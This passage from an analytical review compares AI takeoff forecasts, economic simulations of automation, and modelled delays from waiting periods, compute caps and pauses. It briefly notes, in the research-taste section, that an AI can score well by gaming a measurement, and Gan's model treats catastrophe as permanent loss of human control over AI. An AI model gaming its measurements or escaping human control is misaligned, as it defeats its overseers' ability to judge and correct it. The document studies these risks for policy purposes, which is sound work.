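Davidson and Houlden's four ranges and METR's eight represent uncertainty about numbers. The easiest way to reveal structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the equations, is to change the equations and rerun the model. A forecaster did this in November 2026 with the AI Futures Model's treatment of research taste.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built the new version with the help of Claude Fable 5.2. It separates research taste into two skills. Transfer is the ability to find improvements in small experiments that still work at full scale. A company can check this by running the large experiment, so AI gets clear feedback and should learn quickly. Validity is the ability to choose measurements that reflect what the research is meant to achieve, such as a model that is useful to people and not just good at tests. Feedback on validity is slow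 and ambiguous, and an AI can score well by gaming the measurement.

In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The new version keeps that rate for the skill of transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for the skill of validity. This delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI to February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, the date is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

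So splitting research taste in two makes almost no difference by itself. The 20-month delay comes from the slower rate for validity, which is a guess with a plausible argument behind it. But the AI Futures Model could not have represented that guess, because it has one number for research taste where the new version has two. Its Monte Carlo runs can vary how fast research taste improves as a whole, but they can't simulate an AI that is excellent at running experiments and poor at knowing which ones are worth running.

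This suggests that a sufficient parameter is safe to use if the quantities it combines rise and fall together, and misleading if they change at different speeds. The ratio r has the same weakness, because S combines software that runs more copies of an AI with software that makes each copy more capable. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. In Tadepalli's model, which treats them separately, the return on efficiency is barely above 1 and the return on capability is well above 3.

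### Which conclusions survive

Levins would have looked for results that the models share. The models' milestones differ slightly, but comparing them still shows which conclusions depend on one model's simplifications.

| Conclusion | What the models give | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s if computing power keeps growing | AI Futures Model: 2027. ronbodkin: by early 2029. METR: 2032. | Yes |
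| Progress is slower if ideas get harder to find more quickly | All of them | Yes, but every model assumes it |
| AI does nearly all AI research before 2030 | AI Futures Model and ronbodkin: yes. METR: probably not. | No |
| Software can keep accelerating on fixed computing power | Chan and colleagues: yes, on central estimates. Davidson and Houlden: about 60 percent, at least at first. Tadepalli: 49 percent of draws. METR: never. | No |
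| AI makes ten years of progress in one year | Davidson and Houlden: about 20 percent. Impossible if the room for improvement is small. | No |

The first row is the most important for policy. METR draws the same conclusion more strongly, stating that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. This is a claim of robustness in Levins' sense, but METR bases it on trying variations of the AI Futures Model. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long doubted that software alone could sustain an explosion, has a median of 2040 for full automation. That milestone is broader than the automation of AI research, but so late a median is still a reason not to treat 2036 as the latest date a reasonable person could predict.

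The conclusions that fail to hold across models are mostly the precise ones, as Levins would have expected. METR's model started from the AI Futures Model but gave a later date and no explosion, and its list of omissions shows where to look for the reason. A reader who wants to know whether to expect an explosion can ignore most of the parameters and concentrate on whether AI will ever do all the research and how good its research taste will become.

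### How independent are the models?

Levins wrote of *independent* lies, and his argument requires models whose simplifications differ widely, but the takeoff models are closely related. METR's version and ronbodkin's both modify the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project builds on earlier work by Davidson, and its founder, Kokotajlo, wrote most of the summary of the framework in Davidson's 2023 post. That framework descends from Bio Anchors.

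The links also go in the other direction. Davidson and Houlden took one estimate of the initial speed-up from interviews that the *AI 2027* forecasters conducted. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and others, which takes its values of r from Epoch AI. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates in November 2026, it used a simple model by Davidson as one of its checks.

The same few names appear in the acknowledgements. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt for comments on her article about acceleration at Anthropic, and Davidson and Houlden thanked Lifland and Greenblatt. It is sensible for researchers in such a small field to read each other's drafts, but an error that seems reasonable to one of them has probably seemed reasonable to several.

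Theorists outside the forecasting groups use much of the same material. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI, METR and Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Houlden's paper. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Forethought and the takeoff forecast from *AI 2027*. Someone who puts numbers into these papers' mathematics will therefore probably use the same ones as the forecasting groups, although the mathematics itself need not depend on the sources cited.

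The November revision shows how this affects a forecast. Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- The AI Futures Model, after they had discarded runs that did not match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.
- Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the amount of help that AI gives per point on a capability index gave July or December 2027.
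- Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027.
- Davidson's simple model gave some time in 2027, on the assumption that software alone can sustain an explosion.
- Extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028.

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The extension of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of the six rely on Anthropic's data, METR's analysis of Anthropic, or both. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, most of the dates would be too early.

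Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If n forecasts have errors of the same size, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, their average is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With six forecasts and no correlation, the answer is six. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 1.3, so five of the six methods add very little. Nobody has measured the correlation between takeoff models, and there is no way to do so until takeoffs have happened. But given how much these methods have in common, a high value is more plausible than a low one.

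Benchmarks are another shared source of error. The original anchor of the AI Futures Model, the dates in *AI 2027*, and an extrapolation by Chan and colleagues in which AI can complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028 all rely on the time horizon trend. Naam found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of the tasks AI completed inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. If he is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research, all these forecasts are wrong in the same direction. METR's small model is less exposed to this error because it does not use time horizons.

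Shared data are only a problem if they are wrong, and people with a common background still disagree. Erdil, who knows this literature well and commented on a draft of Davidson's 2023 report, debated Kokotajlo and put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel, who hosted the debate, reports that both thought the situation serious enough to need a plan at either probability. That agreement carries some weight because their forecasts differ, though two people are a small sample.

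The equation for research progress is the closest thing these models have to a core, in Levins' sense. The AI Futures Model, METR's version, Davidson and Houlden's program and the derivation of r all multiply research effort by S^(1 − β), so their agreement cannot test that equation. Economists developed it to explain growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues point out, and it may not hold when software doubles every few months. A better test would use records of how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, along with the progress that resulted. The companies have those records but have published very little of them.

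## Simulations of economic impact

The takeoff models simulate AI research inside a few companies. To estimate the effects on output, wages and jobs, a modeller must also assume how much the world invests in AI, which tasks AI takes over, and how much the remaining human work holds back everything else. GATE combines these assumptions in one simulation with nearly 40 parameters, not counting its optional parts. Other economists have used only a handful of numbers to study the same question, and some of them estimate far smaller effects.

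### Inside GATE

GATE has three modules. The compute module turns money into effective compute. The simulated world can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Software improves according to

(dS/dt)/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is the efficiency of software, I is research spending, θ is a constant, φ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ is the return to spending. With the default values of 0.32 for φ and 0.14 for λ, doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 20 percent.

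This is the research equation from the takeoff models, with money in place of labour. AI in GATE therefore does no research itself and speeds it up only by making the world richer, which leaves more money to spend on it.

The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. That share starts at 10 percent and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 operations. Each of roughly the last six tenfold increases in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report, and Epoch AI gives it a range from 10^33 to 10^41. So this simulation, published in 2025, still relied on the comparison with the brain that the AI Futures Model later dropped.

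The same module calculates how many "digital workers" the available chips can run. Replacing one person for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. Epoch AI assumes the world had 10^28 operations a year for running AI at the start of 2025. That would be enough to run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI had already learned to do it.

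The growth module combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital to produce world output. The planner then divides the output between consumption, capital, chips and research, and the cycle starts again. Once AI can do every task, the world can add workers the same way it adds machines, so population size no longer limits growth.

In GATE, the world economy grows 6 to 60 percent a year while automation is under way, compared with the usual 3 percent, according to Epoch AI. At 6 percent it doubles in 12 years, and at 60 percent in 18 months. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its share in early 2025. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the simulated world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But GATE assumes that AI can do any task given enough compute and innovation.

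One result is plainly wrong. With the default parameters, the planner immediately puts a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. The model's estimate of actual initial spending on computing hardware is $200 billion. Epoch AI attributes this to the assumption that AI can replace people perfectly at every task, without robots or other equipment. The planner's foresight must also contribute, since its investment plan takes into account from the first day that AI will eventually do all the work, which no investor in 2025 knew.

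Some of GATE's other simplifications lower its growth forecasts, and others raise them. It omits technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster, and shortages of training data, which would make it slower. It also has no wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can compare its forecasts with financial markets' expectations, and a labour ministry cannot use it to estimate pay.

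### When human work is the bottleneck

The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much AI can add to output before it can do everything. Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If both amounts are 1, output is 1. If AI raises X₁ to 10 while X₂ stays at 1, output rises to 1.82, and as X₁ grows without limit, output approaches 2. At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes Y = √(X₁X₂), and output keeps growing without limit as X₁ grows.

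Modellers use quite different values. GATE's default is about 0.61, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. Epoch AI chose its value from within a published range of 0.45 to 0.87. The top of that range gives a very different economy:

| Elasticity | Output when AI does 10 times as much of one task | Output when AI does an unlimited amount |
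|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 103 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No ceiling |

These ceilings assume that the amount of work done on the second task stays fixed. If all the workers displaced by AI move to that task, that amount doubles, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 4. GATE's users can assume either that all displaced workers move at once or that none ever do. If AI can also do the second task, there is no ceiling at any elasticity. A low elasticity is therefore a reason to expect slow growth only while some essential work still needs people.

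The evidence supports an elasticity below 1 better than it supports any particular value. Korinek and colleagues trace their 0.5 to a study of three broad groups of occupations, which are much coarser than the tasks in their model, and they note that some estimates exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti argue from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have measured many times and usually put between 0.3 and 0.7. A firm can replace labour with capital partly by changing which of them does a task, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. If that is right, GATE's default is probably too high, and so are its growth rates before full automation.

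Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If the elasticity were above 1, spending should have shifted towards computers as they got cheaper.

Their formula implies that, at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks, which they roughly estimate at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50 percent at the same elasticity and by less than 20 percent at 0.3.

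Software development is a small-scale example. To release software, people have to decide what to build, then write, review and test the code. Suppose AI triples the amount of code a company writes, but its releases rise by only 30 percent.

The formula can reproduce these figures in more than one way. If coding and all the other work have equal weight, three times as much coding gives 30 percent more releases at an elasticity of 0.3. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result if coding has a weight of 35 percent. But unlimited coding could raise releases by only 35 percent in the first case, and by 54 percent in the second. Because the company's figures would fit both cases, they could not show how much further AI coding would help.

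Over time the company might reorganise or use AI for reviewing and testing too, which would increase releases further. Until then, a modeller who assumed that software output had grown as much as coding would overstate the gain in output nearly sevenfold. Even counting releases may overstate AI's economic impact, because GDP depends on what customers value, not on how many programs are released.

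### Automation and past growth

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, people and machines improve at different rates on each task, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that improvements in people's own work and all other sources combined added almost nothing to that growth.

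On this account, growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity would not have occurred. The tasks still done by people would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

The 87 percent depends on a weak measurement. No statistical agency records when each task was automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them in different years. If automation went at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main finding no longer holds. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 brings the lost growth to 134 percent of the total, which means that productivity would have fallen for 73 years.

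They then used a version of the model to project growth at two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and 9 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must fail before then. The comparison still shows that a strong bottleneck (both runs use an elasticity of 0.3) is compatible with either ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on how fast machines improve.

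In the slower run, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever or AI eventually takes over all of them. After that, growth fades in the first case and explodes in the second. GATE assumes the second case, and no record of past growth could confirm or refute that assumption.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the cost saving on that work. Jones and Tonetti report his result as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade, or less than 1 percent in total.

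Korinek and colleagues use the same rule as a first approximation:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × saving on each

Their modest scenario for 2030 gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent. Their extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14 percent. Each input is at most three times as large in the extreme scenario, but together they make the gain 20 times as large.

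The rule is easy to check, and researchers can observe what its inputs describe. It has no elasticity, because a small saving on one task barely makes the others a bottleneck, but it becomes inaccurate for large savings. Researchers can also still disagree about its few parameters. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure.

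Four assumptions account for most of the distance between Acemoglu's result and GATE's:

- **Tasks.** Acemoglu counted a limited set of tasks, while in GATE the set grows until it includes everything.
- **Supply of workers.** A cost saving makes existing work cheaper. GATE also lets the world create as many extra workers as its chips can run.
- **Investment.** GATE reinvests the proceeds in more chips and capital. A calculation of productivity leaves out the output that this extra capital produces.
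- **Horizon.** Acemoglu looked ten years ahead. GATE's highest growth rates come when automation is nearly complete, whenever that is.

The first assumption matters most, because the others add little if AI can do only a small part of the work. Takeoff models are also supposed to help with this assumption. A government cannot choose between Acemoglu and GATE on economic grounds alone, since they differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

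Recent data suggest that Acemoglu's figure was too low. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and does a tenth of the work on them, with a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. With these numbers, the rule gives a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, already a large part of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the inputs are rough. The one-tenth share is a judgement based on surveys of firms, and national statistics do not yet clearly show a gain of this size.

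### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and his co-authors let the user choose the inputs that Acemoglu and GATE differ on. Their website has settings for AI itself and one for how hard displaced workers find it to change occupation. The model behind these settings needs about 30 numbers and solves 44 equations for every simulated month. Many of the numbers the user doesn't set come from US labour statistics, though, so the set as a whole is better measured than GATE's.

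The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, meaning managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62 percent of employment and are the only ones whose tasks AI affects. When AI takes over some of those tasks, employers want fewer cognitive workers, and their pay falls slowly. Until it has fallen far enough, firms lay people off, and those people have to look for work mostly in the other group. The three scenarios lead to these results for 2030:

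| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks that AI performs | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive workers' wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

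A finance ministry can use such a simulation to test whether its present tax and transfer laws would cope with AI's economic effects. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than without AI but total pay is almost unchanged, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. A government that relies on payroll taxes would collect little of it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government would need transfers of about 9 percent of GDP to keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

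Other results are less safe to use because they depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. One is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. Changing this parameter can reverse AI's effect on the average wage. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI at the chosen value of 3, but 9.2 percent lower at a value of 1. GDP rises in both cases, by 32 percent at a value of 3 and 21 percent at a value of 1.

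The speed at which pay adjusts has a similar effect on cognitive workers. If it adjusts at once, their wage in the extreme scenario is 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, their wage is 2.8 percent higher, and 24 percent are unemployed. Cognitive workers lose heavily either way, so a labour ministry has good reason to prepare help for them. But the ministry cannot learn from the model whether to prepare mainly for low pay or for unemployment, which need different programmes.

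It is honest not to assign probabilities to the scenarios, but many readers will take the middle one as the forecast. A survey of 10,980 US adults may reinforce that reading, because the typical answers, when put through the model, raise GDP by 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. But the survey measures expectations, and most respondents have no special knowledge of AI. Tracking the model's inputs will be a better guide. The scenarios stay close together until 2027 and then separate quickly, so a ministry that waits for GDP or unemployment to show which one it is in may have little time left to act.

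The model is least useful for deciding whether to slow AI down. The user enters the rate of AI progress, and the model does not distinguish computing power from other capital. To examine a compute cap, the user would have to guess how the cap changes what AI can do in 2030, which is most of what the policymaker needs to know. GATE can represent a cap on training runs or a tax on chips directly, but its estimate of the effect would depend on the figure of 10^36.5 operations that it takes from 2020 and on the assumption that a planner starts by spending a fifth of world output on AI.

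## Simulated effects of waiting periods, compute caps and pauses

The AI Futures Model is better suited than the economic simulations to questions about slowing AI, because it represents the research that a rule would restrict. In November and December 2026, its builders and two other forecasters estimated what several proposed rules would achieve.

One of these rules is Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a law would impose and an agency could lengthen substantially. He also committed Anthropic to two smaller steps. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will try out a 14-day wait and has postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January.

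Two weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project had proposed a compute cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips, then limit the share used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66 percent without a cap, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate the delay from a 15 percent cap. The project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, starts with a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers.

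### How a rule slows the simulated research

Research effort in the AI Futures Model depends on coding labour, research taste and computing power for experiments, and AI supplies a growing share of the labour and taste. Larsen and Dean point out that a rule can slow development only by reducing these inputs or by making companies use them less efficiently.

A waiting period reduces AI's contribution to research, because the company has to use an older model. Gould and Bostock explain that this slows research only a little at any one time, since the older model is just slightly behind. Suppose a new model would let the company do research 1.5 times as fast as its present one. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. It loses time again with every new model, and each loss makes the next model late, so the total can exceed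 the length of the wait. The rule has the largest effect late in takeoff, when a company could otherwise use one model to build the next in less than 60 days.

A compute cap reduces the share of a company's computing power that goes to experiments and training. Cutting that share from 66 percent to 15 percent immediately removes more than three-quarters of the computing power for this work. In the AI Futures Model, total computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, according to ronbodkin, so the company would need about 17 months to return to the amount it used before the cap. It would then remain 17 months behind the path it would have followed without the cap. The delay to a milestone can be shorter or longer than 17 months, because research also depends on labour.

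A company that postpones a training run can keep improving its algorithms and use the improvements when the run begins. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple assumptions about a company that stops enlarging its training runs for a while. The company might catch up afterwards to where it would have been, losing almost no time, or it might resume progress at the old rate, leaving it behind by the full length of the interruption. AI Impacts thinks the actual effect would fall somewhere between the two. It is also unclear how far companies would catch up after a pause on all capability research, since they may keep collecting chips while they wait.

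### The estimates

| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
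| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15 percent compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls the uncertainty high. For the longer wait he assumed, generously by his own account, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pretraining. Larsen and Dean call their figure of one year a rough estimate. They are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

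Gould and Bostock compare the results with Amodei's own aim. In an earlier essay, he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait gains about four months. Extending their two results in a straight line suggests that a one-year delay would require a wait of roughly six months, though the real relationship may not be linear. The law Amodei describes would let an agency impose a wait that long, and the AI Futures Project's earlier proposal included a nine-month option. Larsen and Dean don't think even a year would be enough, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

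Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is close to Lifland's 3.5 months for a slightly earlier milestone, but both teams ran the same program, so comparing their results only checks the settings they chose. Any mistake in the equations would affect both answers. Testing the result properly would require a model built on different assumptions. In METR's small model, for example, AI currently speeds up research by only about 1.2 times, so making companies use older AI would presumably delay them much less.

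### How far the errors cancel

Some errors cancel when a modeller subtracts one run from another, and a short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a milestone is four years away at the old pace and that AI doubles the pace, so the milestone will arrive in 24 months. A rule that cuts the pace from 2 to 1.6 times the old pace delays the milestone by six months, to 30 months. A rule that cuts the pace only to 1.9 delays the milestone by about five and a half weeks.

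Both of these could be the same 60-day wait. A doubled pace means that AI adds 1 to a pace that would otherwise be 1. If AI's contribution has been doubling every 2.7 months, a model from two months ago adds only 0.6. If it has been doubling every 13 months, the older model still adds 0.9. The closest thing to a measurement is the growth of programmers' uplift, for which the AI Futures Project considered doubling times from two to five months. Those would give delays of 8 months and 3.3 months. (The calculation holds each pace steady to keep the arithmetic short, whereas the simulation lets them grow.)

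An error in the estimate of AI's current contribution matters less. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration at Anthropic anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that acceleration, it is speeding up progress by between 1.24 and 2.6 times. The milestone could then be anywhere from 18 to 39 months away, but a rule that removes 40 percent of AI's contribution would delay it by between three and six months. In this case, the comparison between having the rule and not having it is more reliable than the predicted date. It is no more reliable if the distance to the milestone is wrong, because eight years of remaining progress instead of four would double both the time to arrival and the delay.

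Errors cancel completely only in a stage that the rule doesn't affect, which matters for the later milestones in the table. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more AI research. Many people with later forecasts think this step depends on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. If that work took equally long with or without a waiting period, the 60 to 90-day rule would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the same two months as the earlier milestone, instead of 3.5 to 5 months.

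The rules cause some delay in all these variations. This is only weak evidence that real rules would do the same, because in the equations less research effort always means slower progress. A simulation like this could not show a rule backfiring. A policymaker would have to look at what the modellers left out to find out whether one might.

### What the simulations hold fixed

Companies will react to a rule, so relationships measured under one policy may change under another, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could introduce improvements in steps too small to count, while Lifland's estimate assumes that every step counts. When the wait starts matters just as much. If it started with the first saved version of a model, a company that trained for three months would complete a 90-day wait before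 training ended.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design that tries to close both gaps. Companies would file a fingerprint of each version with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. The rule would compare each version with the last model that had completed its wait, so small changes would count cumulatively. The company could still train the model further. annawang considered blocking that too, but expected developers to respond by submitting fewer versions for testing, and expected better algorithms to accumulate unused in the meantime. A simulation that represents the rule as a number of days omits all of these choices.

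Companies may also cheat. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies to waiting periods as well as compute caps, so a waiting period needs an audit of computing power even though computing power isn't part of the rule.

On the website that sets out the compute cap in full, Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method of logging and classifying work would not withstand determined evasion. They worry especially about research on outside computers and about capability work filed under another label, which can happen without anyone lying. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15 percent could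 be using 21 percent. Its computing power for capability research would then be 13 months behind the unrestricted path instead of 17.

Assuming fixed growth in computing power also leaves out how a slowdown could change investment in chips. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, far more chips would serve customers, which could bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But investors might lose interest in companies that were not allowed to advance. ronbodkin considers a fixed path reasonable for about two years unless the market crashes, and companies do order much of their computing power years ahead. The assumption would be hard to defend for a slowdown of five or ten years.

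Foreign competitors limit what a domestic rule can achieve. If an unrestricted rival is a year behind and keeps its pace, no rule on US companies can delay a milestone worldwide by more than about a year. The estimated effects of the waiting periods fit within that limit. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he thinks it probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei's essay puts more emphasis on domestic rules.

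Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about acting alone, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If companies in both countries used 66 percent of their computing power for capability research, and only the US companies cut this to 15 percent, the United States would still have twice as much for that research as China. But Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when US companies cannot. If three US companies split the US amount equally, each would have about two-thirds as much as a single Chinese project.

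### From months of delay to the risk of catastrophe

A later date makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time well, and the estimates of delay leave that out. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built a small model that includes it. The simulated company starts by giving 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

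dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the company's computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research and rises tenfold during takeoff. Because of the square root, halving x slows research by only 29 percent. Takeoff, which lasts 18 months without the cut, then ends 4.1 months later. If computing power were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months.

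Catastrophe in this model means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its risk at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−Z)

where h is the danger of having a model in use, k is the danger of training a stronger one, and Z is the stock of safety knowledge. If the hazards over the whole takeoff add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means a probability of about 11 percent. Slower research exposes people to h for more months and does nothing about k. It therefore lowers the risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the time gained.

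In the main result, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research early in takeoff. Customers lose about two months' worth of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. The plan cuts H roughly in half in both cases, so whether the final risk is 51 or 14 percent depends almost entirely on the starting probability Gan put in.

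Most of the important inputs are judgements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent, or 25 in the lower case | A worked example by the AI Futures Project; the lower case is a variant |
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | The same example |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40 percent, or 10 in the lower case | The project's judgement about a different policy |
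| Rise in research productivity during takeoff | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Anthropic's recent spending, a fast case |

The 40 percent figure matters most because Gan used it to set how much a month of safety research is worth. The AI Futures Project had given it as the risk if companies had to make a case that their systems were safe. Gan chose to treat that requirement as a 12-month pause, and describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

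Another companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), applies the model to agreements between countries. It calculates that a year of safety research reduces every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. This figure follows directly from the 40 percent judgement, so the companion papers cannot corroborate one another.

Gan's pause also stops the growth of computing power. Under the same equation, if chips kept arriving during the 12 months, research would resume at twice its original speed and takeoff would end only about five months late. A government that ordered a pause without restricting chip purchases would therefore delay takeoff by less than half the time it expected.

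Another of Gan's results, on where the extra computing power for safety should come from, does not depend on the 75 percent. It depends on whether customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs when takeoff ends. If they can use all of them, they lose a lot of service with each month of delay, and taking computing power from customers during takeoff removes about a third more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. If they can use none of them, they lose little from delay, and taking the computing power from research removes about a third more. A regulator can find out more about future demand for AI services than about the probability of catastrophe, so this is a better use of the model. The model still assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses every chip and that the company obeys, and it represents the company's rivals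 as a 12-month limit on delay.

### Which rules change places

The AI Futures Project's ranking of these policies also depends on assumptions. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) judged compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. They thought a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run, so they would combine the two if politically possible.

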